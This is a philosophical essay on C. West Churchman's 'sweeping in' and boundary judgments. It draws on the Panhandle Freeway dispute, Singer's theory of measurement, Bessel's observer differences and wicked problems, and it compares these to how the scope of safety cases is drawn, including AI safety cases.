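# Churchman's sweeping in and the ethics of where inquiry stops

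## Systems, boundaries and safety cases

C. West Churchman (1913–2004) was an American philosopher and systems scientist who asked how anyone can know that a change to part of society is an improvement. He held that whoever plans a road or a school is judging much more than the road or school itself, because the money and land could have gone elsewhere and the effects reach people the planner never thought about. He thought every boundary around a problem is provisional, and inquiry has to keep taking in what it left out. But planners and engineers have to finish their work, and an engineer who must show that a machine is safe before anyone switches it on needs to say what the demonstration covers and then stick to it.

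### A freeway through the Panhandle

In 1951 San Francisco's planning commission approved a state plan for 25 miles of elevated freeway across the city. *Captain Blake versus the Highwaymen* (Johnson, 2008) describes the revolt that followed. One of the last routes in dispute, the Panhandle Freeway, would have run through a strip of parkland and the neighborhood beyond it to join an existing state freeway. Should the city have agreed to it?

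California's highway engineers looked at road capacity and traffic flow, and by those measures the case for a new route was easy to make. In 1962 they forecast that traffic on the bay bridges would soon exceed capacity. Two years later they estimated that the Panhandle route would cost $138 million, against $450 to $520 million for a 1.6-mile tunnel championed by William Blake, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors. The engineers attributed the tunnel's cost to loose sand and shattered rock, but Blake replied that the state was building other tunnels in the area for $16 million and $23 million a mile.

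The route would have displaced people from a poor, largely Black neighborhood that was already taking in families pushed out of the district next door by urban renewal. Highway planners of the time classed such places as "blight" and listed its removal among the benefits. Terry Francois, the city's first Black supervisor, cast the deciding vote against the route in October 1964, calling the area "one of the few pleasant well integrated neighborhoods in our city". By 1966 displacement had become a subject of official study, and *A Report to the San Francisco city-state joint freeway study* (Hal Dunleavy and Associates, 1966) dealt with rehousing along the Panhandle route and a second route on the waterfront. Other cities had built their freeways. *The Interstates and the Cities* (Mohl, 2008) estimates that a single interchange in Miami displaced some 10,000 people and that Cleveland's expressways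 had displaced 19,000 by the early 1970s. Asterisk's *The Highway to NIMBYism* gives a national estimate of 475,000 households.

A freeway also has an opportunity cost, which is what a city gives up by not spending the money on something else. San Francisco in 1966 faced almost no such cost. The federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of interstate highways, and in late 1965 Governor Edmund Brown confirmed that California would lose the $270 million earmarked for the city unless the city used it. A supervisor who considered only the city was therefore choosing between a nearly free road and no road, which shifts the count back toward building. A taxpayer in another state would have seen plenty of other uses for the $270 million.

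A 1973 act of Congress allowed highway money to be spent on mass transit instead. New York moved about $1.4 billion to its aging transit system, and History Cambridge's *A Brief History* recounts that Boston paid for subway extensions the same way. Building the same road through the same houses would therefore have had a far higher opportunity cost after 1973 than in 1966.

The supervisors rejected the freeway for the last time on March 21, 1966, by six votes to five according to Carvala (2023), and the city gave up some $200 million in federal aid. They decided before all the costs and benefits had been counted. A tally shortly before the vote had shown a majority of one for building, but two supervisors changed their minds during a three-week postponement, one of them, Carvala reports, after touring the land the road would cross. Sue Bierman, who opposed the freeway, had complained that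 the engineers still lacked models and drawings, and that "the trees haven't been counted".

### Drawing the line

A system is a set of parts that someone considers together because they serve some purpose, and that purpose determines which parts are included. An engineer who wants to move cars would include lanes, ramps and vehicles. A transit planner with the same map would add buses and trains, and a supervisor might add the tenants. The boundary separates what an inquiry counts as part of the system from what it leaves out. The environment is whatever lies outside the boundary but still affects how the system does. For San Francisco, it included the federal rule that all interstate money had to be spent by 1972, which no supervisor could change and which put pressure on the later votes.

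Batty (2023), in *The boundary problem*, sets out the usual requirement for studying a system formally. The system needs a well-defined boundary beyond which it has no substantial impact, and the systems around it should have minimal impact on it. An urban freeway falls far short of this requirement, since some of its largest effects are on people whom traffic models leave out. Studying the parts of a system separately and adding up the results often doesn't work either. Ackoff, in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, gives the standard reason, which is that each part of an imperfectly organized system can do as well as possible by its own objectives while the whole falls short of what it could achieve.

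So somebody has to decide where the inquiry stops. *Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020) calls such choices boundary judgments, which are open or tacit decisions about who and what an inquiry will consider. Tacit judgments are harder to argue with. The highway engineers left tenants out without needing to decide explicitly whether they mattered, because they measured success by traffic flow, which tenants don't affect.

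Ulrich and Reynolds offer twelve questions for bringing these judgments into the open, each asked about how things are and how they ought to be. A few are useful for examining the Panhandle case. Who benefits? What the city's own planners wrote in 1960 about the purpose of freeways suggests it was mostly suburban commuters. What lies outside the decision maker's control? The supervisors could not control the federal deadline, and the engineers in Sacramento eventually found that they could not control the supervisors. Who speaks for the people who bear the harm and had no part in the design? Here the record is awkward for the freeway's opponents too. By most accounts the protest began among middle- and upper-income homeowners worried about their views, and the poorer neighborhood gained its decisive advocate on the board only in 1964. This fits the warning from Ulrich and Reynolds that every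 approach is partial in two senses, because it selects from what might be relevant and because it serves some parties better than others.

In this case, the boundaries of inquiry moved. Mohl describes how Lowell Bridwell, the federal highway administrator from 1967, pushed state road departments to look past engineering studies and traffic counts to social and environmental effects. The Highway Act of 1968 then required states to provide replacement housing before they took property, although states applied the rule unevenly and there never seemed to be enough housing. Governor Sargent of Massachusetts went further. The West End Museum's *The Inner Belt* describes how he went on television in February 1970 to freeze highway construction around Boston and admitted that nearly everyone had been wrong to think highways were the only answer. A two-year study of the region's whole transportation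 system followed, including buses and subways, and in November 1972 he canceled the roads.

Sweeping in is Churchman's term for enlarging an inquiry to include variables, disciplines or people that it had left out. He took the idea from his teacher Edgar Singer, who had used it in an account of measurement.

### From operations research to the whole system

Churchman was born into an old Philadelphia family and went to a Quaker school, where he became convinced that he should devote his life to helping others, according to *C. West Churchman*, a biography from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. He took three degrees in philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania and wrote his dissertation on logic. During the Second World War he worked on quality control at a Philadelphia arsenal and developed an inspection policy for small-arms ammunition. That job led him into operations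 research, the use of scientific method to help managers make decisions, which had begun with teams of scientists advising the military. In the 1950s, at the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland, he and Russell Ackoff, his former doctoral student, set up the first academic program in the field. Their 1957 textbook, written with E. Leonard Arnoff, was the field's first.

He moved to Berkeley at about that time and stayed. Three colleagues, in the University of California's *C. West Churchman*, credit him with convincing the head of NASA, James Webb, that the agency should work on society's problems. He became associate director of Berkeley's Space Sciences Laboratory, which organized a conference for Episcopal cathedral deans in April 1967, a year after the freeway vote. His talk there, *Ethics of Large Systems* (1967), briefly states what had come to trouble him about his own field.

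Churchman began with the method as its practitioners sold it, using San Francisco's freeways as an example. The analyst finds out people's travel needs, collects data on how well freeways meet them, works out the cost of each possible transportation system, and decides whether the benefits exceed the costs by enough to justify more freeways. Churchman told the deans that if he wanted a contract with one of their churches, he would stop there.

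Churchman said that analysts can't just go out and look at how much a plan costs. A resource that goes into one project is a sacrifice somewhere else, so the cost of a freeway depends on what the city would otherwise have done with the money, and on whether it would have done that well. Even a plain figure for the price of a school building "reflects some judgment about the total system". Churchman's whole system is everything that bears on whether a change is an improvement. He told a group of deans that he knew of no method for understanding it well enough to estimate firmly the true costs and benefits of social change.

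One can object to this argument's step from "elsewhere" to "everywhere". To find an opportunity cost, a planner needs only the best alternative use of the money, and most conceivable uses are plainly worse. Churchman's side can answer that nobody can know an alternative is the best without comparing it with the rest. San Francisco's case gives this answer some support, because the alternative that later mattered most, spending highway money on trains, was not legally available in 1966. His critics have pressed hardest on a separate question, how much precision a decision needs.

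Churchman published *Challenge to Reason* and *The Systems Approach* in 1968. *The Systems Approach* contains his best-known line, that the systems approach begins when one first sees the world through another person's eyes. In *The Design of Inquiring Systems* (1971) he set out nine conditions for conceiving of anything as a system, and he extended the list to twelve in *The Systems Approach and Its Enemies* (1979). The enemies are politics, morality, religion and aesthetics, in which people do not accept the planner's way of reasoning. By then he was calling for radical changes in how people applied operations research. He taught courses on peace and ethics at Berkeley until 1996.

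### Safety cases, and when to stop

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Hospitals, makers of self-driving cars and managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them, as have, more recently, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The scope of a safety case is the system, its uses, its setting, the harms its writers consider and the period for which the argument holds. Closing the scope means fixing all of this so that somebody can judge the case and act on it, and engineers have good practical reasons to insist on that.

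The scope of a safety case is a boundary, and people already disagree about where to draw it. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a model, sometimes for a specific "deployment window", and give too little attention to choices in design and training. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the tests before release are only one step in the argument. An AI developer could reply that nobody can check a safety case unless it covers something definite. Both points are fair, and the dispute resembles the one over the Panhandle. In each, one side has a question it can answer in the time available, and the other can name something important that the question leaves out.

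Churchman asked a group of deans, in effect, what entitles anyone to stop inquiring and act if no boundary is final, and he went through the replies he knew. The skeptic gives up because nobody knows what they are talking about, which Churchman allowed as a vacation that everyone may take from time to time. The optimist starts small, avoids irreversible changes, and learns about a larger system at each step. The Pentagon's operations researchers had progressed in much this way, from minor problems in the field to planning for the whole Department of Defense. Churchman found this answer appealing, but it assumes that small improvements in the social world add up to large ones. He thought scientists who relied on that assumption should give some evidence for it, especially as there seemed to be good evidence against it. He even said that systems science needed a theological foundation, and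 insisted to his skeptical business students that he was not joking.

None of this would have settled how a San Francisco supervisor should vote. Nobody had counted the trees, but the federal money would lapse during further study. Anyone who signs a safety case is in much the same position, with a list of things nobody has investigated and a date by which someone has to decide.

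## Sweeping in as a method of measurement

Sweeping in began as a way of handling measurements that don't match. Singer (1873–1954) taught philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania for more than thirty years after working in William James's psychology laboratory at Harvard. Ing and Metcalf (2023), in *Reframing Systems Thinking for Systems Changes*, trace his experimentalism back to the American pragmatists of the 1890s. Churchman edited Singer's posthumous *Experience and Reflection* (1959), which was the main source for his own *Singerian Inquiring Systems* (1970), a draft chapter of *The Design of Inquiring Systems*.

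Singer started from metrology, the science of measurement, which Churchman thought philosophers had neglected. They had written about its formal rules, such as that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. Singer was more interested in the steps a person takes to get a number, and in what justifies believing that the number describes something real.

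### When every reading agrees

A reading is the result of going through those steps once. In Churchman's example, he measured an alcove for a desk. He read the tape to the nearest quarter inch and measured two or three times, since he didn't want to haul the desk back to the store. If every attempt gives the same width, most people will stop measuring.

That is fine for a desk, but it is weaker evidence about the alcove than it looks. If only the object or only the measuring rod changes length, the readings will drift and a careful observer will notice. If neither changes, the readings will agree, but they can also agree when both change. For instance, if the rod and the object are made of the same metal, they stretch and shrink together as the room warms and cools, and the readings stay the same.

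A hundred more readings of the same kind can't distinguish a steady object from one that swells along with the ruler, or rule out changes too small for the ruler to show. Likewise, when a scientist's data fit a theory, more data of the same precision will never eliminate a rival theory that fits them equally well. Adding observers doesn't help either, because people with the same bad habit will agree with each other. Churchman (1962), in *On Inquiring Systems*, considered the idea that an observation is objective if other observers share it, and replied that the number of observers seems irrelevant and their quality is what counts.

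Singer's rule was that when all the readings are identical, the inquirer should measure more finely until they differ. This assumes that a finer level always exists. Churchman calls the move to a finer level partitioning. A description P is partitioned into two or more narrower descriptions, P₁, P₂ and so on, if everything that fits one of them also fits P, and everything that fits P fits exactly one of them. For example, "at least 48 inches but less than 49" divides into four quarter-inch bands, and each band divides again. Churchman admitted that assuming there is always a finer level is a commitment about what nature is like, and that it may shut out something important, such as what is unique about an individual person.

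When the readings disagree, someone must judge whether the disagreement means anything. For lengths, statistical methods can help separate random scatter from a real difference. Churchman lists three things an inquirer may do about a real difference. The inquirer may revise the hypothesis, either by adding variables or by changing the form of the equation. The inquirer may also revise how the readings are adjusted, which can include discarding some as badly taken, or tolerate the inconsistency until there is more evidence.

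Finer measurement doesn't tell the inquirer which of these three responses to choose. Churchman first considers a stronger claim, that if two contrary hypotheses both fit the readings, some finer level of measurement will rule out at least one of them. He gives up this claim because general theories are very resilient and because readings depend on theory. He keeps only the more modest assumption that refinement will eventually force the inquirer to choose among the responses. Sweeping in is a way to carry out the first response, using a variable that often comes from another science.

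### A barrel that wears out

Churchman had spent the war years working on ammunition tests, and his chapter uses one as an example. To test a batch of bullets, an inspector fires a sample through a standard barrel and measures how fast each one leaves it. Every shot wears the barrel a little, so the velocities fall as the test goes on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inspector fires several hundred bullets and looks at five of the readings, which fall from 2,802 feet per second on the first shot to 2,760 on the 401st. A straight line fitted to these five readings slopes down by 0.1 feet per second per round. The velocity that the bullet fired on shot *i* would have had in a new barrel is therefore its reading plus 0.1 × (*i* − 1).

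| Shot | Reading (ft/s) | Correction for wear | Adjusted velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,802 | 0 | 2,802 |
| 101 | 2,788 | 10 | 2,798 |
| 201 | 2,778 | 20 | 2,798 |
| 301 | 2,772 | 30 | 2,802 |
| 401 | 2,760 | 40 | 2,800 |

The correction shrinks the spread from 42 feet per second to 4. If the army requires at least 2,790 feet per second, four of the five bullets fail on the raw readings, but all five pass on the adjusted ones.

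The correction assumes that barrel wear caused the readings to fall. But if the inspector fired the bullets in the order the factory made them, and a machine had been putting in slightly less powder each hour, the readings could fall in the same way and the correction would let bad ammunition through. The inspector can't tell the two causes apart from the five readings alone, and would have to do something else, such as shuffling the bullets before the test or firing the last few through a new barrel.

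Churchman anticipated the worry that if inquirers may adjust their data to preserve their picture of the world, they could preserve any picture at all. He mentions the astronomers who put the earth at the center of the universe, whose theory was flexible enough to survive a great deal of conflicting evidence. He answers that people who raise this worry want a final authority, and that Singer's kind of inquiry has none because its checks are spread through the whole system.

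This would not reassure anyone who had to fire the ammunition. I think his own example gives a better answer. Barrel wear belongs to physics and can be checked separately from the readings it explains. A gauge can measure the worn bore, and a new barrel should bring the velocity back up. If the gauge finds no wear, the correction has to be dropped. Unlike an excuse made up to fit the data, something swept in from another science usually comes with its own tests.

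### The astronomer in the measurement

Churchman's other example comes from astronomy. In his simplified account, Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, who ran the observatory at Königsberg in Prussia, accounted for discrepancies between observers by sweeping in their reaction times, a psychological variable.

In the 1790s, astronomers timed a star by watching it cross a wire in the telescope while listening to a clock and estimating the fraction of a second. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal at Greenwich, dismissed an assistant named Kinnebrook who kept recording the crossings late, by half a second or more. Bessel read about the case two decades later and decided that carelessness couldn't explain it. Hoffmann's *Constant differences* (2007) uses Bessel's 1823 report to show his reasoning, which was that Kinnebrook must have wanted to get closer to the times his employer thought correct, so a persistent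 difference had to be involuntary.

Bessel then compared his observations with those of his colleagues. Walbeck recorded the same stars 1.041 seconds later than Bessel on average, and Argelander 1.22 seconds later. Observers normally thought they were accurate to one or two tenths of a second. Repeating the observations, the usual remedy, would not have helped, because each man's own results agreed closely and the problem appeared only when they were compared with another observer's.

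In May 1823 Bessel wrote to the astronomer Friedrich Struve, who observed 0.22 seconds earlier than Walbeck. Bessel took Walbeck to be 1.02 seconds behind himself, which put Struve 0.80 seconds behind. He therefore predicted that Struve and Argelander would differ by 0.42 seconds, which they could check when Argelander visited. By July, however, Bessel wrote that his own gap with Struve might widen to 1.2 seconds within a few years. He was sure that he didn't observe correctly, and equally sure that at least two of the other three didn't either. He concluded that nobody could count on absolute times.

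Bessel suggested that people need different amounts of time to coordinate what they see with what they hear, which is close to the idea Churchman credits him with. But Hoffmann finds that Bessel's discovery did not initially lead to permanent controls, because simple measures were enough for everyday work. One of Bessel's correspondents pointed out in 1821 that an observer who is late is equally late for every star, so the results stay accurate as long as no second observer takes over in the middle of a series.

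The astronomers arranged the work so that the difference between observers could not affect the answer. This does not obviously fit any of Churchman's three responses, since the astronomers didn't add a variable, correct the readings or put up with an inconsistency. This approach often takes the fewest resources, and it gives an inquiry a good reason to keep a narrow boundary.

It works less well for longitude, which astronomers found by comparing the star time at two places, usually with a different observer at each. The earth's rotation moves a point in Switzerland about 300 meters in one second, so a one-second difference between two observers would put one observatory that far out of place. *Exit the frog, enter the human* (Canales, 2001) describes how Adolph Hirsch, the director of a small observatory at Neuchâtel, ran into the problem while measuring the difference in longitude between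 Neuchâtel and Geneva, and responded with some of the first experiments on how quickly people react to a signal. Here astronomy did take in another science, because the purpose had changed and the boundary used for cataloguing stars was no longer good enough.

Hirsch concluded that observers must remeasure their personal corrections at short intervals. Canales points out that this requirement was a heavy burden for large observatories with many observers but a light one for Hirsch's. This doesn't show that he was wrong, but people who propose to widen an inquiry may have something to gain from it.

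Bringing in the observer also started an argument about which science should study the observer. Hirsch thought the differences lay mainly in people's brains, while Charles Wolf in Paris put them down to skill and education. The Viennese physiologist Sigmund Exner named the phenomenon "reaction time". In 1893 the psychologist James McKeen Cattell claimed in *On Errors of Observation* that it was psychology's job to supply physics with the formulas it needed to remove such errors in special cases.

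Schaffer (1988), in *Astronomers Mark Time*, disputes the story that psychologists solved the problem for astronomy. He argues that the managers of the great observatories dealt with it themselves, by watching their subordinates closely, dividing up the labor and mechanizing observation. Canales thinks this account also ties the problem too closely to one field, since astronomers like Hirsch did not believe that discipline was the solution. On either view, several kinds of knowledge, including office management, could be applied to the same second of delay.

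### Which science to try next

Singer listed the sciences into which a discrepancy can send an inquirer, and Churchman sets out the list as a kind of ladder. It begins with logic. Arithmetic adds numbers, geometry adds points, lines and planes, kinematics adds time, and mechanics adds mass. Physics adds groups, fields and statistical laws. Biology adds function and purpose, psychology adds mind, and sociology adds groups of minds. At the top is ethics, which adds ultimate purpose and moral laws. Barrel wear would come from physics and Hirsch's reaction times from psychology.

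Churchman liked Singer's ordering of the sciences as a catalogue of opportunities but had serious doubts about it as a hierarchy. Experts dispute many of the steps. Some logicians deny that arithmetic adds anything to logic. Statistical laws are basic in quantum mechanics, so physics can't be placed neatly above mechanics. Computer scientists describe machines as having purposes, a concept that Singer's order reserves for biology. Singer was also unclear about what each new level adds. He sometimes treated a new concept as impossible to define in terms of the ones below it, and sometimes defined it that way, as when he explained life and purpose in physical terms.

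The ladder is also a poor guide to the order of search. Churchman says it would be foolish to try the lower sciences first and move up only when they fail. When two laboratories follow the same procedure and get different results, a well-known cause is that they trained their observers differently, and going through every physical variable before asking about that would waste time. He also saw no sound reason to start with logic, since one can regard logic as derived from the way people communicate, and so as a branch of sociology.

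I think this criticism is right, and it weakens the method. With a fixed ladder, an inquirer would at least have known what to try next and when the list had run out. Without one, the inquirer has a set of places to look and must rely on judgment and experience to choose among them. An expert on ammunition thinks of the barrel immediately, but in 1796 even the Astronomer Royal didn't think of involuntary differences between observers. People are worst at choosing where to look when a variable from an unfamiliar science matters most.

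### Where the appeals end

Churchman uses a story about a bag of sugar to show how inquiry can stop. He buys a bag marked five pounds and finds at home that it weighs four and a half. He takes it back to the store, where the manager's scale reads five. They go to a druggist, who has finer scales, has no stake in the dispute, and regularly checks his balance against standard weights. In general, if two measuring systems disagree at one decimal place, a third that is accurate to the next place or better can settle the disagreement, provided that everyone agrees about how the three systems work.

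The druggist decides in Churchman's favor. The grocer, a man of principle, insists on going to the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, which reports 4.5238 pounds. He could still appeal to some international body. "But eventually the process must stop," Churchman writes, and it stops at the Bureau because the community of people who weigh things has designed its system with the Bureau as the final check.

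People had to build this arrangement. Churchman recalls that the length of an inch was not always the same in the United States, and that it took legislation and new federal agencies to produce enough agreement. He also denies that the stopping place is arbitrary. The Bureau must have a sound theoretical basis for approving a method of measurement, and one can judge the Bureau by how finely it measures and how cheaply it keeps the system going. The grocer has good reason to accept its answer, even though one can always imagine a further appeal.

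Yet Churchman writes in the same chapter that Singer's kind of inquiry "has no real terminating point on any issue". He says the time to "rock the boat" and look for a rival hypothesis is when data and theory fit together nicely. He thinks professors with well-established theories should encourage their students to attack those theories with equally plausible ones. He wanted some people to defend the accepted view while others attacked it, and he thought the system should intensify the dispute between them.

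The two positions are compatible if the inquiry continues after the quarrel ends. Churchman distinguishes tactical decisions, which take some authority for granted, from strategic ones, which don't. The quarrel over the sugar is tactical. The Bureau's methods are a strategic matter and remain open to question, and he notes that the accuracy of length measurement improved from a thousandth of an inch to a hundred-millionth in two centuries. The store can keep selling sugar while that inquiry continues. On this view, even a settled result is something the community has decided "is to be taken" as true, with a margin of error.

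The pragmatist John Dewey had a simpler stopping rule. He held that a measurement describes reality if using it works out satisfactorily, so if the desk fits, the length was right. Churchman objected that most American drivers would have said the internal combustion engine had worked out satisfactorily, until they learned about air pollution. He added that "works out" is far less precise than the measurements it is supposed to justify. Making it precise would require measuring the real value that people get from measuring lengths, and he thought nobody knew how to measure real income even approximately.

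That is a fair objection to Dewey's rule as a general test of truth, but a weaker one to using the rule to decide when to stop measuring an alcove. The sugar case is easy for a similar reason. The dispute is over half a pound, so nothing the Bureau could find in the fifth decimal place would change who owes money to whom. In the ammunition test, by contrast, taking in one more variable turns four failures into passes, and taking in another (the powder) could turn them back. Churchman's rule is to look for a rival whenever everyone agrees, but it doesn't specify how hard to look, or how to recognize in advance whether the next variable will matter only in the fifth decimal place. The difficulty is much greater in the areas to which he wanted to extend the method, such as housing and taxes, where he said politics and law would have to do what statistics does for lengths.

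## Why Churchman held that no boundary is final

Churchman thought that the builder's bill was only the start of an answer to what a town's new school really costs, and that a full answer would require knowledge of the whole society. A grocer who doubts his scale can send the sugar to the Bureau of Standards to be weighed, but no bureau can determine the real cost of the school.

### What a school costs

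Laid out in full, the argument from opportunity cost in Churchman's 1967 talk to the *Annual Conference of Episcopal Cathedral Deans* has seven steps:

1. A change is an improvement only if its benefits are greater than its costs.
2. The cost of using money, land or labor on a project is what people give up elsewhere because the project has used it.
3. To know what people give up, an analyst must know how somebody would otherwise have used the resource, and whether they would have used it well.
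4. The other uses lie in other parts of society, and what happens in each part depends heavily on the rest.
5. A statement of what one project costs therefore contains a judgment about the whole of society.
6. Nobody understands the whole of society well enough to make that judgment with confidence.
7. So nobody can say with confidence what one project costs, or whether it is an improvement.

Suppose a town spends $2 million on a school that its residents value at $2.6 million. The gain looks like $600,000, but the town could have spent the money on a clinic. If the clinic would have been worth $3 million, the town lost $400,000 by choosing the school. If a shortage of nurses would have left the clinic half empty and worth only $1.5 million, the school was the better choice by $1.1 million. The builder's bill is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the town has to know the supply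 of nurses, which depends on what hospitals elsewhere pay and how many nurses the state's colleges train.

Churchman's example was a fierce argument then going on in California over Governor Ronald Reagan's mental health policy. As Churchman understood him, Reagan believed that the state was giving up too much to care for the mentally ill, and that society would gain from the savings. His opponents disagreed. Both sides could have accepted the same hospital budget and still disagreed about what the hospitals cost, because they had different ideas about what the money would do elsewhere.

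The difficulty grows when the burdens fall on people not yet born. Churchman said that planners can't forecast what will happen in a century and don't know how to relate the next generation's interests to those of the present one. He thought that Plato, Aristotle, Hobbes and Marx had all tried to describe the whole of society because they saw that rational improvement required it, but that none of their descriptions had enough detail to help anyone design a transportation system.

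The third step treats two questions as one. A planner can separate what people would in fact have done with the money from what they would have done if they had managed it well. The first question calls for a prediction about a particular budget, which a school board can often make by asking the treasurer. Churchman usually wanted an answer to the second, which calls for an idea of how the budget ought to work. A board that claims only to be doing better for the town than the likely alternative needs to know much less than one that claims to be improving society, so the argument is strongest against people who make the larger claim.

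Later writers usually state Churchman's conclusion in terms of boundaries. A post by csl4d (2018), in *The “enemies” of the systems approach*, summarizes Churchman's last major book by saying that the boundaries of social systems are "subject to debate". Werner Ulrich, who studied with Churchman, writes that every definition of a problem depends on earlier judgments about the relevant whole system. Reynolds (2003) draws on Churchman to recommend that people be aware of the boundaries within which they work and apply their expertise. The sentence "every boundary is provisional" summarizes Churchman's view in these later terms. It does not occur in his talk to the deans or in his papers of 1966 to 1968 on models, information and wicked problems, where he wrote about parts and wholes.

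The summary is fair, but it shifts the emphasis. Churchman's steps are about what an analyst doesn't know, whereas Ulrich's boundary judgments are about what somebody has chosen, and so about who should answer for the choice. Churchman's emphasis is clear in a passage from his *Challenge to Reason*, quoted on the site Quotewise. He asks how anyone can improve a large system without understanding the whole of it and, if that is impossible, how anyone could come to understand the whole.

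### The branch bank

One response is to build a model large enough to include everything that matters. By the mid-1960s this seemed more feasible. In *On Large Models of Systems*, Churchman (1966) told a computing conference at Stony Brook, New York, that analysts could solve problems with about 20 variables and ten equations in 1945, and with a million variables and 30,000 equations twenty years later. At that rate, he reckoned, they might manage 100 billion unknowns by 1984.

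In these models, a formula called the objective function relates each activity to some quantity people want more of, such as profit or the number of qualified graduates. Equations called constraints limit the activities, since money and time run out. The computer looks for the plan that gives the most of the desired quantity within those limits. Churchman imagined a day when citizens would write down what they wanted and what they were willing to do, and a computer would print out their laws.

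Churchman objected to the assumption that the information a model needs is already out there for the builder to collect. He dismissed the more usual objections to such models. To the claim that nobody can put numbers on human values, he replied that people do it all the time in dollars, houses and deaths. He also saw little reason to distrust computers, whose makers seemed to him to take more care over reliability than the makers of most large equipment.

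A builder who wants to model the American financial system will describe each branch bank by its customers' needs and its capacity to serve them, then work out how best to run it. But much of what a branch does is store and retrieve financial information, and a branch may not be the right way to do that. Churchman suggested that people might easily do without checks and bank notes, which he considered antiquated. A builder who includes the existing branches in the model has assumed that society needs them.

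The builder of a financial model needs correct information, but to find out which information is correct, he has to understand how all the parts of the financial system ought to fit together, and he was building the model to learn that. Even a simple cost raises this problem. A bank's records show what it paid for labor and materials, but it may have paid the wrong prices or managed the work badly.

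Circular dependence isn't always a problem. In a pair of simultaneous equations, each unknown depends on the other, yet we can solve for both. The large models do something similar with costs. Churchman mentioned a technique, the "dual", which calculates how much each constraint costs. Suppose a bank has 100 hours of staff time. Counter service earns $30 an hour but can use only 60 hours, and lending earns $20 an hour and can use 80. The best plan gives 60 hours to the counter and 40 to lending. One more hour would go to lending, so an hour is worth $20. The calculation produces the plan and the opportunity cost together, so neither has to be known first.

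Suppose the bank could also offer payments by telephone, which would earn $50 an hour and use as much time as the staff could give. An hour is now worth $50, so every hour at the counter loses $20. No solution of the first model could have shown this, because the model left out telephone payments. Churchman's circle is therefore serious when the missing information is an option or purpose that nobody has considered, and much less serious when the builder has the right list of activities and lacks only the prices. The branch bank was a well-chosen case, since many customers now move their money by phone and seldom visit a branch.

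### Rival models

Churchman rejected the ambition to build a single model that grows until it contains the world, though sweeping in is easily mistaken for such a plan. He traced the ambition back to Plato and Democritus, said that system scientists were still using it to sell their work, and called it "dangerously wrong, pigheadedly wrong". He also rejected the practical person's advice to do whatever is feasible, and he thought that managers who relied on intuition had less and less excuse for knowing nothing about models.

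Churchman wanted to preserve disagreement. He described a large planning model as a story about what the world is like and could be like, unsurpassed in its detail, and two storytellers can tell different stories. On Vietnam, he proposed that two teams each build a model interpreting all the data, one to show that American policy was correct and the other to show that it was wrong. The public would listen to both and decide which to accept, if either. He wanted people to try the same approach in education, health and urban development.

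Churchman thought that analysts already worked like this in private. Members of a good operations research team argue fiercely, and one of them often pushes a view the others oppose. Then the team agrees on one consistent proposal for the briefing, and the decision maker never hears the argument. Churchman considered that argument the crucial part of the study.

In *Real Time Systems and Public Information*, Churchman (1968) applied a version of the method to the question of whether to build computer systems that would inform citizens about policy and legislators about public opinion. On one view, citizens have goals and need accurate facts to pursue them, so the government should build the systems and teach people to use them. On the other view, information is a means for one group to influence another. A single public system would then be a tool for whoever designed it, so the country should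 have competing ones.

Churchman's defender of a single system says that its designers can warn citizens about unreliable information, and that a well-documented fact remains a fact whatever anyone wants. The opponent replies that a person can deceive others with true statements by how he selects or presents them. If Americans are told that the Soviet Union will soon produce more engineers than the United States, the effect is different during a panic about the arms race than in an ordinary year. Churchman sided with the opponent, mainly because he thought that people who insist on objective information are trying to avoid a moral commitment.

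Churchman thought there were limits on what information can mean. He held that some social goals are legitimate and others are not, and that valid information directs people toward the moral ones. This is a poor test of validity. Whether the Soviet Union trains more engineers is a question of fact, and a government that judged figures by their moral usefulness could justify hiding the awkward ones. His point about deception needs only the weaker claim that somebody chose which figures to report, and that others should be able to challenge the choice.

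Rival models share a weakness with the metal ruler in Singer's account of measurement. Two teams can disagree about everything they discuss and still leave out the same thing. A model built to support the Vietnam War and one built to oppose it might both measure success by American interests, and someone who heard only those two would have no reason to notice. Someone also has to choose which two views get a team and a budget. A third team might help, but there is no obvious number of teams at which to stop.

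Still, the proposal gives people a way to reach a decision without a model of the whole. Churchman ended the 1966 paper with Singer's view that an inquirer who has put a conclusion through the most severe test he can imagine has done the best that inquiry can do. An inquirer can meet that standard by a deadline, but how good it is depends on what he can imagine and on whether he invited anyone who would imagine a more severe test.

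### Part of the problem

Churchman (1967), in *Wicked Problems*, a guest editorial in the December issue of *Management Science*, asked whether analysts have a right to solve only a manageable piece of a large problem, as they usually do. In a seminar, Horst Rittel, who taught architecture at Berkeley, had used the term "wicked problem" for social problems that are badly formulated, involve many people with conflicting values, and have confusing effects on the whole system. Attempts to solve them often make things worse.

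Churchman described two ways people try to tame such a problem. They may create a feeling of agreement, or they may, as operations researchers do, carve off a piece, solve it, and leave the rest to a manager. He thought the second method tames only the growl, so that the problem "no longer shows its teeth before it bites". People then believe someone has dealt with the whole problem, and he considered this deception especially bad when it leads them to think something dangerous is safe.

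Churchman concluded that analysts do wrong, morally, when they tame one piece of such a problem and leave the rest untamed. He knew that this would seem ridiculous to management scientists, whose teachers had told them to work only on feasible problems. Taken literally, the principle makes everyone wrong, because he also argued that nobody understands the whole. By this standard, a city that housed a hundred homeless families without ending homelessness would have done wrong.

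*The wicked, wicked problems* gives another reason to doubt the literal version. It criticizes the contrast that Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber later drew between wicked problems and the "tame" problems of science. Problems in the natural sciences are also often entangled with other problems and with politics. If so, a problem's connections can't be enough to make a partial solution wrong, since scientists have made a great deal of progress with partial solutions.

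The charge of deception is much harder to escape. Churchman thought it a weak defense for an analyst to say that he had told the manager plainly what the study left out. Months of expensive data collection and a large computer program give the impression that the analysts have solved most of the problem, whatever they say, and any con man knows how to mislead people with complete frankness. If California's highway engineers had delivered 300 pages of traffic forecasts with one true sentence noting that the figures ignored displaced tenants, a busy supervisor would still have come away thinking about traffic.

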